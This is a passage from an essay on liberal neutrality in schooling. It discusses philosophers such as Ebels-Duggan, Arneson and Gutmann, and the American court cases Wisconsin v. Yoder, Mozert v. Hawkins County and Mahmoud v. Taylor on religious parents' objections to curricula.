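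Clayton therefore comes closer than Mill, Ackerman or Feinberg to the position that Gutmann attacked, at least to its ban on adults steering children toward a way of life. Franklin-Hall thinks the position cannot deliver the neutrality it promises, because parents bear some responsibility for whatever outlook their child starts with. If a couple keep their son away from church so that he can decide later, he may grow up thinking that not going is normal. Franklin-Hall adds that such an upbringing may strongly predispose children to a liberal view of life, and that parents cannot realistically teach a sense of justice without embedding it in some larger view of the world.

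Clayton could answer that the couple acted for neutral reasons, whatever the effect. But he based his case on what the grown child could reasonably object to. Someone who becomes religious at thirty may regret a childhood without prayer as bitterly as someone else regrets a childhood full of it. If the couple's good reasons are an adequate answer to that person, it is unclear why a grown child's possible regrets should count so heavily against religious parents.

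### Neutral among schools, or fair to each person

Ebels-Duggan draws nearly the opposite lesson from the difficulty of neutral upbringing. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she proposes letting parents choose among schools with different outlooks, which is meant to take neutrality "to a higher level".

Ebels-Duggan's argument that no single kind of school can be neutral depends on the difference between presenting several views neutrally and teaching that they are all equally good. Suppose a teacher describes possible careers to a class that includes children of pacifists. If she says joining the army is wrong, she takes the pacifists' side. If she presents it as a matter of taste, like the choice between nursing and accounting, she contradicts them, since pacifists think nobody should be a soldier. She could in principle describe the army without implying either view, but her pupils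 would have to distinguish a teacher who talks as if all the careers were equally acceptable from one who believes they are. Ebels-Duggan thinks this is too much to expect of young children. And since adults disagree about which questions are settled, a teacher can take sides just by treating a question as open.

Ebels-Duggan keeps a version of neutrality of justification. She requires that the justification for a law be compatible with the views of all reasonable citizens, so that each can accept it without giving up what she believes. This asks less of citizens than many political liberals do, who want them to set their religious and moral views aside when they argue about laws. She thinks no common curriculum can meet this standard, but a system of parental choice, within limits, can.

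In a Lutheran school, for instance, a teacher could say that Lutheranism is true, describe other faiths fairly and explain why a Lutheran should respect the people who hold them. Ebels-Duggan suggests this may teach respect better than a neutral lesson would. Pupils can see that their teacher is being fair to a view he rejects only if they know he rejects it.

Parental choice does not satisfy everyone either. Schouten thinks that any education for autonomy will plausibly require children from different backgrounds to learn together, and a citizen who agrees with her will not easily accept public money for separate schools. The effects will also be unequal, because a large church can fill a school in a small town and a single Zoroastrian family cannot. Ebels-Duggan does not promise equal effects, and she leaves open whether vouchers, charter schools, home schooling or some mixture would work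 best. But the state would still have to decide what limits to place on parents' choices, and some parents will reject whatever limits it sets.

The philosopher Peter de Marneffe proposes judging educational policies "by carefully considering the burdens that individuals bear under various policy alternatives", rather than by asking whether a school is neutral (quoted in Pike, 2023, *A Contractualist Approach to Politicized Education*). To judge the religion course, a board would ask how attending it would affect a devout girl, and how dropping it would affect a classmate who knows nothing about his neighbors' faith. It might then let parents withdraw their children, which would relieve the girl's parents but create a new burden for any pupil who wanted to attend and whose parents said no. According to Pike, Gutmann recommends a similar compromise in which schools offer sex education and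 parents can opt out, although she thinks a democracy has the authority to abolish it or make it compulsory for all.

Pike applies the same test to individual lessons and finds that whether a teacher should be neutral changes from one moment to the next. A teacher might stay neutral on a tax proposal and, an hour later, rightly refuse to be neutral about slavery.

Weighing burdens directs attention to the people a policy affects, but the weights are open to dispute. Parents who believe that lost faith leads to damnation will say that the course could do their daughter more harm than anything else in her life. An official who doesn't believe in damnation will think that it only takes up an hour of her week. Another of de Marneffe's ideas could partly answer this. Mandle (2008), in *Liberal Neutrality Conference*, reports a talk in which de Marneffe listed twelve kinds of reason that cannot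 justify coercive laws that limit liberty, including that something displeases God. By the same rule, the board would presumably leave damnation out of its calculation but count the parents' distress. Those parents might well reply that their objection was never about their distress. De Marneffe also admitted that he could find no morally relevant feature that all twelve reasons share, so his list may be right even if no single idea of neutrality explains it.

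### Is neutrality worth wanting?

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks neutrality would be a mistake even where the state could achieve it. In his essay *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003), he describes neutralists as taking the old idea that the state should not take sides in religion and extending it to every controversy about how to live.

In a later talk that Mandle summarized, Arneson questioned why the state should treat disagreements about the good life so differently from disagreements about justice. Citizens argue about taxes as fiercely as about prayer, and the state taxes them anyway. A neutralist may reply that the state has to stay out of disputes about the good only when both sides are reasonable. Arneson asks what "reasonable" means. If it covers everyone who responds to reasons at least a little, they will be too varied to agree on any principle of government.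 If it covers only people who have weighed all the evidence properly, they will no longer hold different views of the good, and the state will have nothing to be neutral about.

Arneson's example was sex between people of the same sex. A state could defend it by citing a general right to choose, but he thought promoting tolerance and equal opportunity would eventually require the state to declare such sex good, or at least not bad. This argument has some force in schools, because a teacher who tells a gay pupil only that his classmates must leave him alone does less for him than one who tells him that nothing is wrong with him.

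But a neutralist can offer this pupil more than a right to be left alone. Brighouse wrote in 1998 that gay American teenagers attempted suicide at several times the rate of their heterosexual peers, possibly because many had never seen anyone like themselves living a fulfilling life. If that is the reason, he argued, schools should show them such lives for the sake of equal opportunity. A school could do this without ranking gay relationships against celibacy, although some parents would certainly take it as an endorsement.

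Ebels-Duggan answers Arneson's question about reasonable people by using "reasonable" to describe how a person wants to share power, not how well he has weighed the evidence. A Baptist can think her Hindu neighbor is badly mistaken about God and still call him reasonable, because he wants to live with her under laws they can both accept. People who are reasonable in this sense can disagree about the good forever. This leaves the other half of Arneson's dilemma, that such varied people may agree on very little. Ebels-Duggan concedes that it will sometimes, perhaps often, be impossible to find a policy they can all accept.

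Patten concedes more than Ebels-Duggan does, so his position is harder to attack. He grounds neutrality in a particular liberal value, that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good, and doesn't claim that this foundation is itself neutral. The value gives the state a weighty reason to treat rival conceptions equally, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. In his view, people whose way of life is hostile to the self-determination of others have no claim to neutral treatment, because they would be demanding an opportunity that they deny to others.

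The minister in the earlier example makes music compulsory because she believes that a life with music is better. If she is right, Arneson can have no objection in principle to her reason. Patten can agree that she may sometimes go ahead, but he would add that she owes something to the families who wanted sport, because their taxes and their children's time are supporting someone else's idea of a good life. This seems right about the parents, but it is less clear what it implies for a six-year-old, who doesn't yet have much of a conception of the good to live by. To protect the child, Patten would have to appeal to the adult she will become, as Clayton does.

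### What each author can still hold

Nobody in this dispute can defend full neutrality of effect, though Raz's point that neutrality comes in degrees gives a state some reason to reduce unequal burdens when it can do so easily. Rawls can still defend neutrality of aim for all public policy, and neutrality of justification for constitutional essentials and basic justice. Raz, a perfectionist, rejects both as rules for the state.

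Brighouse can claim neutrality of justification only if trust in reason is not a matter of faith for the parents who object. Losing that argument would not defeat his position, since he thinks the state does not owe neutrality to children. Gutmann cannot claim neutrality of aim, because her schools deliberately incline children toward ways of life that suit democratic citizens. She can still claim a limited neutrality of justification if she defends those schools by appealing to the needs of democracy rather than the superiority of an examined life.

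Clayton can apply neutrality of justification to parents as well as schools, but he needs his own grounds for including parents, because Patten thinks the fairness that binds governments does not bind private individuals in the same way. Patten can accept neutrality of treatment as a reason that other reasons may outweigh. Ebels-Duggan can apply neutrality of justification to a system of schools, but not to any one school in it. De Marneffe can apply it to laws that restrict liberty, while judging schools by the burdens they impose. Arneson does not need any of the three kinds of neutrality, but he needs a way to decide which ideas about the good life a public school may teach as true.

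## Is showing children many ways of life neutral? Three American court cases

Even while philosophers disagree about neutrality, a school can show pupils many ways of life and recommend none. Mill's examiners and Ackerman's globe are both versions of this approach, as is a weekly course in comparative religion. Some religious parents object that showing children other ways of life is already a kind of teaching, and they have made this argument in American courts.

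Parents usually sue under the Free Exercise Clause of the First Amendment, which forbids the government to prohibit the free exercise of religion. To win, they first have to show that a lesson burdens their religion, which is different from showing that it is biased. But judges can hardly decide whether exposure to other views burdens a religion without saying something about how it affects a child.

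### Yoder: the Amish and high school

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, kept their children out of school after eighth grade, and the state convicted them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), six of the seven U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part ruled for all three fathers.

Chief Justice Burger's opinion describes two harms without clearly separating them. First, high school would expose Amish teenagers to "worldly influences" that contradicted their beliefs, and to pressure from classmates to conform. Second, high school would take them away from their community at the age when they had to learn the work of an Amish farm or household. The second harm would remain even if every teacher were even-handed, because the law made parents send their children away when the parents' religion told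 them to keep their children close. Later judges have disagreed about which harm decided the case. Burger also wrote that few other religious groups could make as convincing a case as the Amish, who had lived apart for almost three centuries.

Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the Court had considered only the parents' wishes. One child, Frieda Yoder, had testified that high school was against her own religion, so Douglas agreed with the result for her father, but nobody had asked the other two families' children. He wrote that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer" and would then have to break away from the Amish tradition. Three of his colleagues explicitly disagreed with him, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)* (Foster, 2009). Justice Potter Stewart pointed out that nothing in the record suggested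 the children's beliefs differed from their parents'.

Douglas's proposal still takes a side, though it is attractive. If a judge questions a fourteen-year-old girl before high school, her answer will reflect what her Amish upbringing has led her to want. Sending her to high school first, so that she can give a better-informed answer, would decide the case against her parents before she is asked.

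Feinberg accepted the Court's decision because he thought two years of school mattered little to the child and might be crucial to the sect's survival. Bandman finds this puzzling from a defender of the child's right to an open future, and asks how many pupils who leave after eighth grade ever go back. If few do, they lose much more than two years of school.

### Mozert: a reading series that ranked nothing

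In 1983, the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of readers published by Holt, Rinehart and Winston for grades one to eight. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian with three children in the county's schools, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade book. She spent more than 200 hours studying the series and sorted her objections into seventeen categories. For example, she objected to a passage that said Leonardo da Vinci's creative mind "came closest to the divine touch", because she thought it taught that man was God.

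Frost's main objection was to the series as a whole. She testified that her children could learn about other religions and philosophies, but that if a book described one in enough depth to undermine her beliefs, the teacher would have to tell them it was wrong. The Holt readers presented many outlooks with no indication of which was right. Frost thought this taught pupils that all religions were merely different roads to God.

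At first, a few schools let the children of objecting parents leave the room and work from an older textbook. The school board ended these arrangements in November 1983, and schools briefly suspended several children who refused to read the new books. Seven families sued. A federal trial judge ruled that the schools had to excuse the children from reading class and awarded the parents $51,531, mostly for private school fees and legal costs.

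An appeals court reversed his decision. Chief Judge Lively's opinion in *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987) held that the government burdens a person's religion when it makes her affirm or deny a belief, or do something her religion forbids. In 1943, the Supreme Court had protected Jehovah's Witnesses whose schools made them salute the flag, which they regarded as worshiping an image. In 1963, it had protected a woman who lost unemployment benefits because she would not work on her Sabbath. Lively pointed out that the state had done more than expose her to the fact that other people work on Saturdays.

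The Hawkins County families had not shown compulsion of this kind. No pupil or teacher testified that a child had been made to profess anything. When asked about a story, pupils were free to give the Bible's answer. Lively also distinguished civil tolerance, which means living peacefully beside people of other faiths, from religious tolerance, which means accepting their faiths as equal to one's own. A public school may teach civil tolerance, but it may not require pupils to profess religious tolerance. He thought *Yoder* rested on facts too unusual to help these parents, who wanted their children to live in the modern world.

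Judge Danny Boggs reluctantly agreed with the result but disagreed with the reasoning. He recalled that until the 1960s the Catholic Church kept an index of books that it was a mortal sin to read. A Catholic pupil of that time was forbidden by her religion to read Hobbes, so a school that assigned him would have compelled her to break its rules. Boggs saw no important difference between that pupil and the Frost children. He ruled against the families only because he thought the Supreme Court had never authorized judges to supervise a curriculum in this way. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

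Lively's argument shows that exposure is not coercion in his sense, but the county had claimed more than that. Its superintendent had sworn that neither the books nor the teachers promoted "any particular value or religion". Tennessee law required the schools to teach character, though, and someone had chosen the stories. The parents counted 47 stories that referred to a religion or grew out of one. Three were Christian, and none was Protestant. The parents' expert wanted more about Christianity and Judaism, but Lively replied that members of smaller faiths might then feel slighted, and that balance "lies in the eye of the beholder". He is probably right about balance, but that makes the superintendent's claim harder to believe.

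### What an even-handed lesson teaches

Boggs quoted a poem by Edwin Markham in which a man draws a circle to shut the speaker out and the speaker draws a larger one that takes him in. Boggs meant that the board should have made room for these families. The legal scholar Nomi Stolzenberg used the poem's first line as the title of her 1993 article, *"He Drew a Circle That Shut Me Out"*, in which she argued that the parents had reason to fear inclusion itself.

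Suppose a class reads a Hopi creation story, a Buddhist tale and a parable from the Gospels, and the teacher asks what each one means to the people who tell it. She never says that any of them is false. But a girl who has learned at home to judge every other story by the Bible has to set that standard aside for the lesson and treat the parable as something that some people believe. Stolzenberg argued that this treatment turns religious truths into opinions, which individuals may choose or drop. On her view, the detached way of studying beliefs has its own history and commitments, and children can absorb it without hearing anyone contradict their parents.

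This objection is stronger than a complaint about the choice of stories, because a better selection would not answer it. Even fifty Protestant stories would still be items for children to compare. The objection also explains why Frost could accept an occasional mention of other views but not the whole series.

But the trial did not settle the empirical question of what children actually absorb. The parents' witnesses said only that the readers "could" or "might" lead pupils away from their faith. The Colombian lessons on religious equality suggest that the danger is real but that most children can learn about rival views and keep their own. Many believers also study other religions with detachment at work and pray at home.

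Macedo accepts much of Stolzenberg's description but denies that it is a reason to change anything. In *Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism* (1995), he grants that a liberal civic education will favor some religious convictions over others, and adds "So be it." He argues that a liberal state needs citizens who can cooperate with people of other faiths, and that public schools should leave aside the question of which religion is true. If a child's faith weakens because she has learned to understand her neighbors, he thinks the state owes her parents no apology. He gives up neutrality of effect, as Rawls does, and justifies the lesson by its public purpose.

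His reply depends on whether citizens need the particular lesson. Judge Cornelia Kennedy argued in a separate opinion in *Mozert* that they did. The county wanted to teach "critical reading", in which pupils evaluate what they read and form their own judgments, and she thought this required all pupils to discuss stories about difficult moral questions. Boggs was not persuaded. The excused children were getting good grades, and when the board's lawyer asked the board's own expert whether this meant they were learning what the state wanted, the expert said that critical reading was very difficult to measure. If the board could not say what these children had failed to learn, it had a weak case that democracy required them to learn it from the Holt readers.

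### Offsetting the effects

The political philosopher John Tomasi thought liberals owed such families more than Macedo offered. Strike (2004) describes the argument of Tomasi's *Liberalism Beyond Justice* (2001) in *Is Liberal Education Illiberal?*. Citizens of a liberal state learn to argue in public without relying on their religion, and this habit spills over into their private lives. This burdens some of them much more than others, like an uneven tax. Tomasi says the state is responsible for effects it can foresee, even if it doesn't intend them, so it should reduce the burden on those who bear the most. He calls this "tax-flattening", and the Mozert parents are his leading example. He would do this only for people willing to treat those of other outlooks fairly.

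Strike doubts that anyone could work out who is owed relief. He thinks teaching a subject honestly means teaching pupils to value what its practitioners value, such as an elegant proof or a truthful explanation. This burdens some religious families, and also people he calls philistines, who want schooling only for income and status. To relieve both groups, a state could teach only useful skills. Biology teachers could then leave out evolution more easily, and poetry teachers, in Strike's example, might cover career opportunities in the greeting card industry. But that curriculum would burden families who think learning is good in itself, and it would misrepresent the subjects. Strike expects a "bewildering array of claims" for compensation, and he advises teachers to teach their subjects with integrity rather than try to work out who should be compensated.

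Replying to Strike in *Is Liberalism Liberally Educative?*, Arcilla (2004) objected that philistines are hardly a minority in need of protection. He invites readers to imagine a minister of culture announcing compensation for philistines because television has become too excellent. The joke points to a real problem for Tomasi's scheme. People disagree about what the background culture is, so the scheme faces Raz's problem of choosing a baseline.

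Strike's argument works well against trying to account for every burden, but less well against a simple remedy for an obvious one. In Hawkins County, the excused children read an older book in the library, and Boggs found no evidence that this had done any harm. Excusing children lets the families who object most avoid the lesson, but it doesn't make the lesson neutral.

### Mahmoud: storybooks without an opt-out

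In 2022, the school board of Montgomery County, Maryland, added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary English lessons. For the first year, parents could have their children excused. The board ended these opt-outs in March 2023, saying that schools could not manage the growing number of requests and that pupils from families like those in the books might feel stigmatized when classmates left. Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox parents sued. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the parents were likely to win, and ordered the board to notify them before the books were used and to excuse their children while the case continued.

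Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called the five disputed books "unmistakably normative". In *Uncle Bobby's Wedding*, a girl named Chloe learns that her favorite uncle will marry his boyfriend. Everyone else is delighted. When she asks why he is getting married, her mother says that grown-ups who love each other sometimes do. Alito took this to mean that love is all a marriage requires, whatever the sex of the couple. In *Prince & Knight*, a whole kingdom celebrates the wedding of two men, and Alito thought a small child would conclude that the wedding must be a good thing.

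Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, read the same story as about a child who is afraid of losing her uncle's company. Chloe tells him she wants them to keep having fun together and never mentions that he is marrying a man. Sotomayor thought the books conveyed that gay and transgender people exist and that their families may be happy for them. She compared the books with the many other children's books that end in a wedding.

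Both descriptions fit the text. The characters in *Uncle Bobby's Wedding* all take it for granted that two men may marry, so nobody argues for it. To a child who has heard otherwise at home, that may be more persuasive than an argument, as Stolzenberg would have expected. But a school that had only stories in which a man and a woman marry would also be teaching children what to regard as normal.

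The justices also disagreed about the board's advice to teachers. If a child said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, the board suggested that the teacher call the comment hurtful. Alito saw this as a reprimand for a religious belief. Sotomayor pointed out that he had left out the child's opening words, "That's weird", and that the board had a gentler answer for a child who said her religion forbade being gay. In that answer, which is close to Lively's civil tolerance, the teacher would say that she understood the belief, that not everyone shared it, and that people can respect each other anyway.

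Another piece of the board's advice is harder to defend as neutral. If parents asked whether the school was trying to make children reject what they learned at home, teachers could answer that the purpose was to show "there is no one 'right' or 'normal' way to be". The board offered this as reassurance, but it contradicts the belief, held by many of the parents, that God had made a right way to be.

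The Montgomery County books are a less clear case of mere exposure than the Holt readers, which set many outlooks side by side. Alito said the lessons went far beyond exposure, but that exposure was not the test. In his view, a court should ask whether instruction would "substantially interfere" with a child's religious development, considering the child's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses pupils to conform. Sotomayor noted that the order covered any use of the books in class, even reading one aloud without comment.

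The majority never mentioned *Mozert*, but little of Lively's reasoning survives. The majority did not require, as he had, that someone be compelled to affirm a belief or perform an act. It also relied on Burger's remarks about influence to treat *Yoder* as a general principle, though Lively had confined the case to its facts. Sotomayor relied on the other harm in *Yoder*, that the law had made Amish parents do what their religion forbade. Judge Kennedy had accepted that excusing pupils was impractical because Hawkins County used its reading textbooks in other subjects, but Alito wrote that Montgomery County could not avoid its duties by designing a curriculum that made opting out difficult.

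Vicki Frost would therefore have a much better chance today of getting her children excused. She might still lose if a judge decided that the Holt readers presented their many outlooks neutrally. But the judge would first need to answer Stolzenberg, who denied that setting beliefs side by side is neutral.

An opt-out is also a simple form of the relief Tomasi wanted. Sotomayor's fears about opt-outs resemble Strike's. She expected objections to lessons on evolution and books about women's achievements, and thought that poorer districts would drop contested books because they could not afford the lawsuits. Relief for other families would then harm children with gay parents.

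Lower courts have begun to apply the ruling. In December 2025, a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered Lexington's public schools to make reasonable efforts to keep certain picture books away from a kindergartner while his father's lawsuit continued. That month, the Supreme Court also told an appeals court to reconsider, in light of *Mahmoud*, a case that does not involve what children read: a challenge by Amish families and schools to New York's vaccination requirement.

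## Gutmann's second objection: why should freedom of choice outrank everything else?

An opt-out lets one family avoid a lesson, but somebody still has to choose the lesson for everyone else. Gutmann first objects that neutral schools are impossible. Her second objection is about who would have the authority to require them, and it would stand even if someone managed to design one. In a passage that Κύρκου quotes, she writes that public schooling cannot be neutral among conceptions of the good life, and that if it could, "we would not and should not care to support it".

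### The argument, step by step

Gutmann makes this argument in the first chapter of *Democratic Education* and again in her 1993 article. She doesn't number its steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. Reasonable people value civic virtue as well as individual freedom.
2. No school can give children as much as possible of both, and reasonable people disagree about which should give way.
3. A rule that schools must widen choice and favor no conception of the good settles this disagreement in favor of freedom.
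4. Parents and citizens have a legitimate interest in passing on some of their values, whether or not those values are correct.
5. So a person who ranks freedom and virtue correctly does not thereby gain authority to impose that ranking on other people's children.
6. Therefore nobody may impose neutral schooling on citizens who have not agreed to it.

Gutmann supports the first two steps with familiar conflicts. People want free speech, but they also want others not to spread harmful lies. They want to be able to leave a marriage, but they also value stable families. Some would settle for freedom for themselves and virtue for everyone else, but that can't work as public policy.

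The claim that being right is not enough is more surprising. Gutmann first uses it against Plato. She argues that even if somebody could identify the one best life, imposing it on people who remain unpersuaded would violate democratic principles. As Sherry points out, this argument doesn't rely on the usual reply that nobody can identify that life. Gutmann adds that the best life for people brought up to it from birth may not be the best for people brought up differently. If philosophers proved that scholarship was the highest calling, a woman who had raised cattle for forty years might still be better off raising cattle.

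In her 1993 article, Gutmann gives the example of imperial China, which for thirteen centuries supported schools and filled government offices through examinations. At its best the system helped many people rise, but she thinks the state had taken over a decision that belonged to its citizens.

She makes much the same criticism of liberals who would impose autonomy. Κύρκου quotes her calling their theories "profoundly undemocratic" because they need a philosopher-king to enforce the correct policies on misguided parents. She even criticizes John Dewey, the American philosopher best known for linking education with democracy. Sherry reports that Gutmann found his theory insufficiently democratic because it would hold communities to what "the wisest and best parents" would want. Gutmann published her essay "Undemocratic Education" in *Liberalism and the Moral Life*, a collection edited by Rosenblum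 (1989).

A neutralist can answer that liberals usually protect people from the majority without waiting for its consent. For example, voters may not establish a church, however many want one. On this view, neutrality is a limit on what anyone may do to children, and the neutralist need not claim that freedom is the best thing to give them. Gutmann also limits majorities, so she cannot reply that they may do as they please. She has to show that imposing her limits on people who never agreed to them is easier to justify than imposing neutrality.

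### Liberty or virtue

Gutmann thinks the two sides are stuck because they have accepted a bad question. One side says schools should leave children free to choose among the widest range of lives, because freedom is the paramount good. The other says schools should lead children to choose the best life, because virtue is the paramount good. Gutmann sums up the choice as "Give children liberty or give them virtue" and calls it "a morally false choice".

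Gutmann's reason is that forming a child's character limits the child's later choices without determining them. Suppose a girl's parents and teachers bring her up to be honest and hardworking. She will probably never be tempted to make a living by fraud, but she could still become a nun, a union organizer or a jazz drummer.

Some of this forming has to happen before a child can weigh reasons. In the book, Gutmann argues that children first come to be repelled by bigotry and only then appreciate the arguments against it. She denies that they learn bigotry is bad by meeting it as one conception of the good life among many and then hearing it criticized. If a liberal criticizes a bigot for failing to treat other people's views of life as equally good, the bigot can readily accept this, since he sees no need to treat those people as equals.

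The virtue she wants also includes much of what liberals mean by freedom, because it includes the ability to deliberate among conceptions of the good. She thinks people who reason well but lack character become sophists, who use moral arguments to justify serving their own interests, while people of sturdy character who cannot reason live by habit and authority. She also does not want to give up freedom for virtue. She accuses philosophers who admire societies united by a single common good of wanting to live in Salem without believing in witches, and says all such societies have been repressive.

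All this shows that freedom and virtue often support each other, which few liberals would deny. It doesn't show that they never conflict, and Gutmann herself says that no education can maximize both. A high school with one free period a day may have to choose between a required community service course and a list of electives. Calling the choice between liberty and virtue false doesn't settle which one the school should offer. Gutmann would let citizens debate the question and decide.

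### Is this the choice Ackerman offered?

In 1993, Gutmann used Ackerman's remark about master gardeners to represent the state of individuals, and she described liberal neutrality as insisting "that education not predispose children toward any conception of the good life". That is unfair to Ackerman, who lets parents raise a small child in one culture. Gutmann is more careful in her book, where, as quoted by Κύρκου, she qualifies the liberal aim of the widest choice with "given the constraints of cultural coherence". So she knew about his exception. But in the same passage she offers only two options, "Let children define their own identity or define it for them", which leaves out Ackerman's gradual handover from parents to child.

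A second inaccuracy matters more to the argument. The liberal Gutmann describes believes that freedom of choice is the paramount good, whereas Ackerman tried to avoid ranking goods at all. Suppose a father wants the school to hide other ways of life from his son because virtue matters more than choice. Ackerman would reject this reason because the father claims to know better than his neighbors how people should live. He would object just as firmly if the father said that choice matters more than virtue. Ackerman's rule may in effect rank freedom first, as Gutmann argues, but that ranking is not his reason for the rule.

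Gutmann could repair the argument by aiming it at Ackerman's rule of conversation. Many citizens think compassion is a good reason for a school policy, whether or not it depends on a view of the good life, and they have never agreed to leave such reasons out. This version seems to deserve an answer as much as the original does. It also doesn't depend on how much early coherence Ackerman allows, because he would still have educators widen the range of lives that older children consider, even where parents and voters objected.

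Gutmann also responds to Ackerman's gardening image. Ackerman asked who can tell a weed from a flower. Gutmann defends the wish of parents and communities "to prune and weed [children's] desires and aspirations" (quoted in Sherry). She answers that citizens may have to decide without being certain, and may get it wrong.

Gutmann's treatment of Mill also changed. According to Hauptli, her book presents him as the philosopher of the state of individuals, but in a note to her 1993 article she says that no major classical liberal, including Mill, defended individual rights by appealing to neutrality. If she is right, the demand for neutrality came mainly from Ackerman and other liberals of her own time, and this part of her case never applied well to Mill.

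### Who decides instead

Gutmann calls her alternative "conscious social reproduction". Citizens deliberately decide together how to educate the people who will later govern with them. They need not reproduce their society as it is, and they must not reproduce its injustices. Two principles limit what they may decide. Nonrepression forbids the state, and any group within it, to use education to stop children from thinking rationally about different ways of life and kinds of society. Nondiscrimination requires schools to educate every educable child well enough to take part in democratic politics.

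Within these limits, citizens are allowed to be wrong. Sherry quotes Gutmann: "democracy is valuable for far more than its capacity to achieve correct outcomes". A majority may choose the textbooks, for example, but it may not ban library books arbitrarily or require schools to teach creationism. Sherry agrees about creationism but finds Gutmann's reasons rather indirect. She suggests a simpler reason. Lessons on evolution should teach a theory along with the tools for attacking it, while the sects that want creationism in schools regard the answer as beyond question.

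The scheme assumes that people want to decide together. In the book, Gutmann says that "we" are committed to collectively re-creating the society we share. Hauptli asks his students whether this is true of everybody, of most people or only of a majority. A sect that wants to be left alone might say it never made this commitment. Gutmann could reply that its children will be citizens anyway, and its members will live under laws that other people's children make.

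### Does her ideal favor people who deliberate?

Gutmann admits that nonrepression "is not neutral among conceptions of the good life". It requires schools to teach the civic virtues, so a town that voted unanimously for strictly neutral schools would break her rules. She also concedes that democratic education will make it harder to pursue ways of life that depend on suppressing politically relevant knowledge. Adults may live unexamined lives, but schools will not treat the examined and the unexamined life as equally good preparation for citizenship.

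A critic can say that Gutmann has merely replaced the state of individuals, which suits people who like to choose, with a state that suits people who like to deliberate. A man who wants his children to trust the elders of his church will be unhappy with both. Κύρκου reports that the political philosopher Brian Barry charged Gutmann with smuggling autonomy into civic education by presenting it as something citizens need.

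Gutmann is consistent about neutrality, since she never claims it for her own view, but that doesn't answer every form of the objection. If being right doesn't give anyone the authority to impose neutrality, it is not obvious why it should give anyone the authority to impose nonrepression. Suppose nine-tenths of a town belong to one church and vote to remove every other religion from the curriculum. Gutmann would overrule them, and she could not justify this by citing their agreement.

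Her reason is that the limit comes from democracy itself. The members of a club may vote on almost anything, but they can hardly appeal to the value of voting to justify denying the vote to everyone who joins next year. Similarly, citizens who keep the next generation from thinking about alternatives use their share in government to deny others a real share. This reasoning works well for knowledge of the law or of a rival party's arguments, but less well for rival ways of life, because a person can vote sensibly on road taxes without ever having considered becoming a Buddhist. To cover ways of life too, Gutmann needs her claim that political and personal judgment require mostly the same skills, which Neufeld and others dispute.

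Her better reply is that her limit leaves dissenters more to decide than neutrality would, though both bind people who reject them. The churchgoers may not stop the school from describing other religions, but they may still raise their children in the church and vote for a school that openly praises diligence and compassion. Strict neutrality would forbid the school to praise either.

Some critics think Gutmann gives politics too much importance. Κύρκου notes that political participation plays a small part in most people's lives, so it is hard to see why preparing for it should come before every other aim of schooling. Galston supports civic education, and even calls for a pantheon of heroes, but he holds that political goods do not outrank all others in every circumstance. Gutmann makes some room for this by letting "the most strongly committed parents" use private schools. Κύρκου objects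 that private schools charge fees, so the option goes to parents who can afford it rather than to those with the strongest beliefs.

Murphy comes close to using Gutmann's own argument against her. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, offered teachers a website with moral lessons to draw from the attacks, and a dispute followed over what those lessons should be. Murphy argues that imposing partisan ideas of civic virtue on pupils violates the civic trust that public schools depend on. Parents who never agreed to neutrality may not have agreed to a particular version of patriotism or tolerance either. Gutmann would say that this is why citizens should debate the matter and vote. That answer is fair but incomplete, because parents who lose the vote still have to send their children to the lessons.

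Somebody also has to decide what counts as repression. A university teacher writing in Public Discourse worried, after assigning another of Gutmann's essays, that academics might protect one version of liberalism by mislabeling its rivals as repressive. The essay was about universities, but schools could make the same mistake. By Gutmann's definition, parents who teach that marriage is for life are repressive only if they also try to keep their children from considering other views. An official who dislikes the belief may call the parents repressive without checking whether they do this.

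### Can a vote bind children who had no vote?

Gutmann tells citizens who object to what schools teach that the values are "the product of a collective decision to which you were party". The decision is legitimate, even if it is wrong, as long as it deprives nobody of the chance to take part in later ones. This is a reasonable reply to an adult who lost a vote, but not to a six-year-old, who had no part in the decision, or to an immigrant mother who is not yet allowed to vote.

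Small children cannot consent to any system of schooling, including a neutral one. Gutmann's answer is that citizens learn to govern by "first being fairly governed as children", and that they must afterward have a right to govern themselves. Children are owed an education that will let them, as adults, help to overturn the decision about how they were schooled. They can start practicing self-government early. At the Laboratory School that Dewey ran in Chicago, even the youngest pupils took on some responsibility for decisions, although they did not vote on hiring.

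A right to overturn the decision is worth little to someone whose schooling made sure she would never want to. Barry points out that governments use mass schooling to teach children that their political system is uniquely wonderful, and that democracies do this too, if more mildly. Brighouse raised the same difficulty about approval that schools have helped produce. Nonrepression is supposed to prevent this, but someone has to enforce it against the majority. Gutmann gives this job mainly to teachers. Sherry reports that Gutmann also lists the reasons they are currently in no position to do it, including low pay, low status and little control over their own classrooms.

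Even if the rule worked perfectly, a school could prepare a girl to vote and still fail her in other ways. The philosopher of education Josh Corngold makes this objection using the example of sex education, which Gutmann would let a local majority abolish. A fifteen-year-old in a town that has done so may learn to read, argue and follow an election, and so be able to take part in future decisions, but not learn how contraception works until after she has needed it. Corngold argues that Gutmann focuses so heavily on conscious social reproduction that she gives too little weight to the basic interests of individual children, especially their future interest in autonomy.

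Corngold does not want neutral schools either. In *Moral Pluralism and Sex Education* (2013), he cautions against surveying the different views of sexual morality in a "value-neutral" manner. He is equally wary of dropping the subject, teaching only biology and disease prevention, or telling pupils exactly how to conduct their sexual lives.

Gutmann could reply that nonrepression already protects the girl, since people's ways of life differ a good deal over sex, and a town that hides the subject restricts what its children can think about. But that would mean Gutmann was wrong to let the town abolish the course. Κύρκου follows a reading by the political theorist Ian MacMullen that explains why she did. On this reading, Gutmann may hope that schools will make children autonomous, and may argue for it in public, but she can require it only where democracy depends on it.

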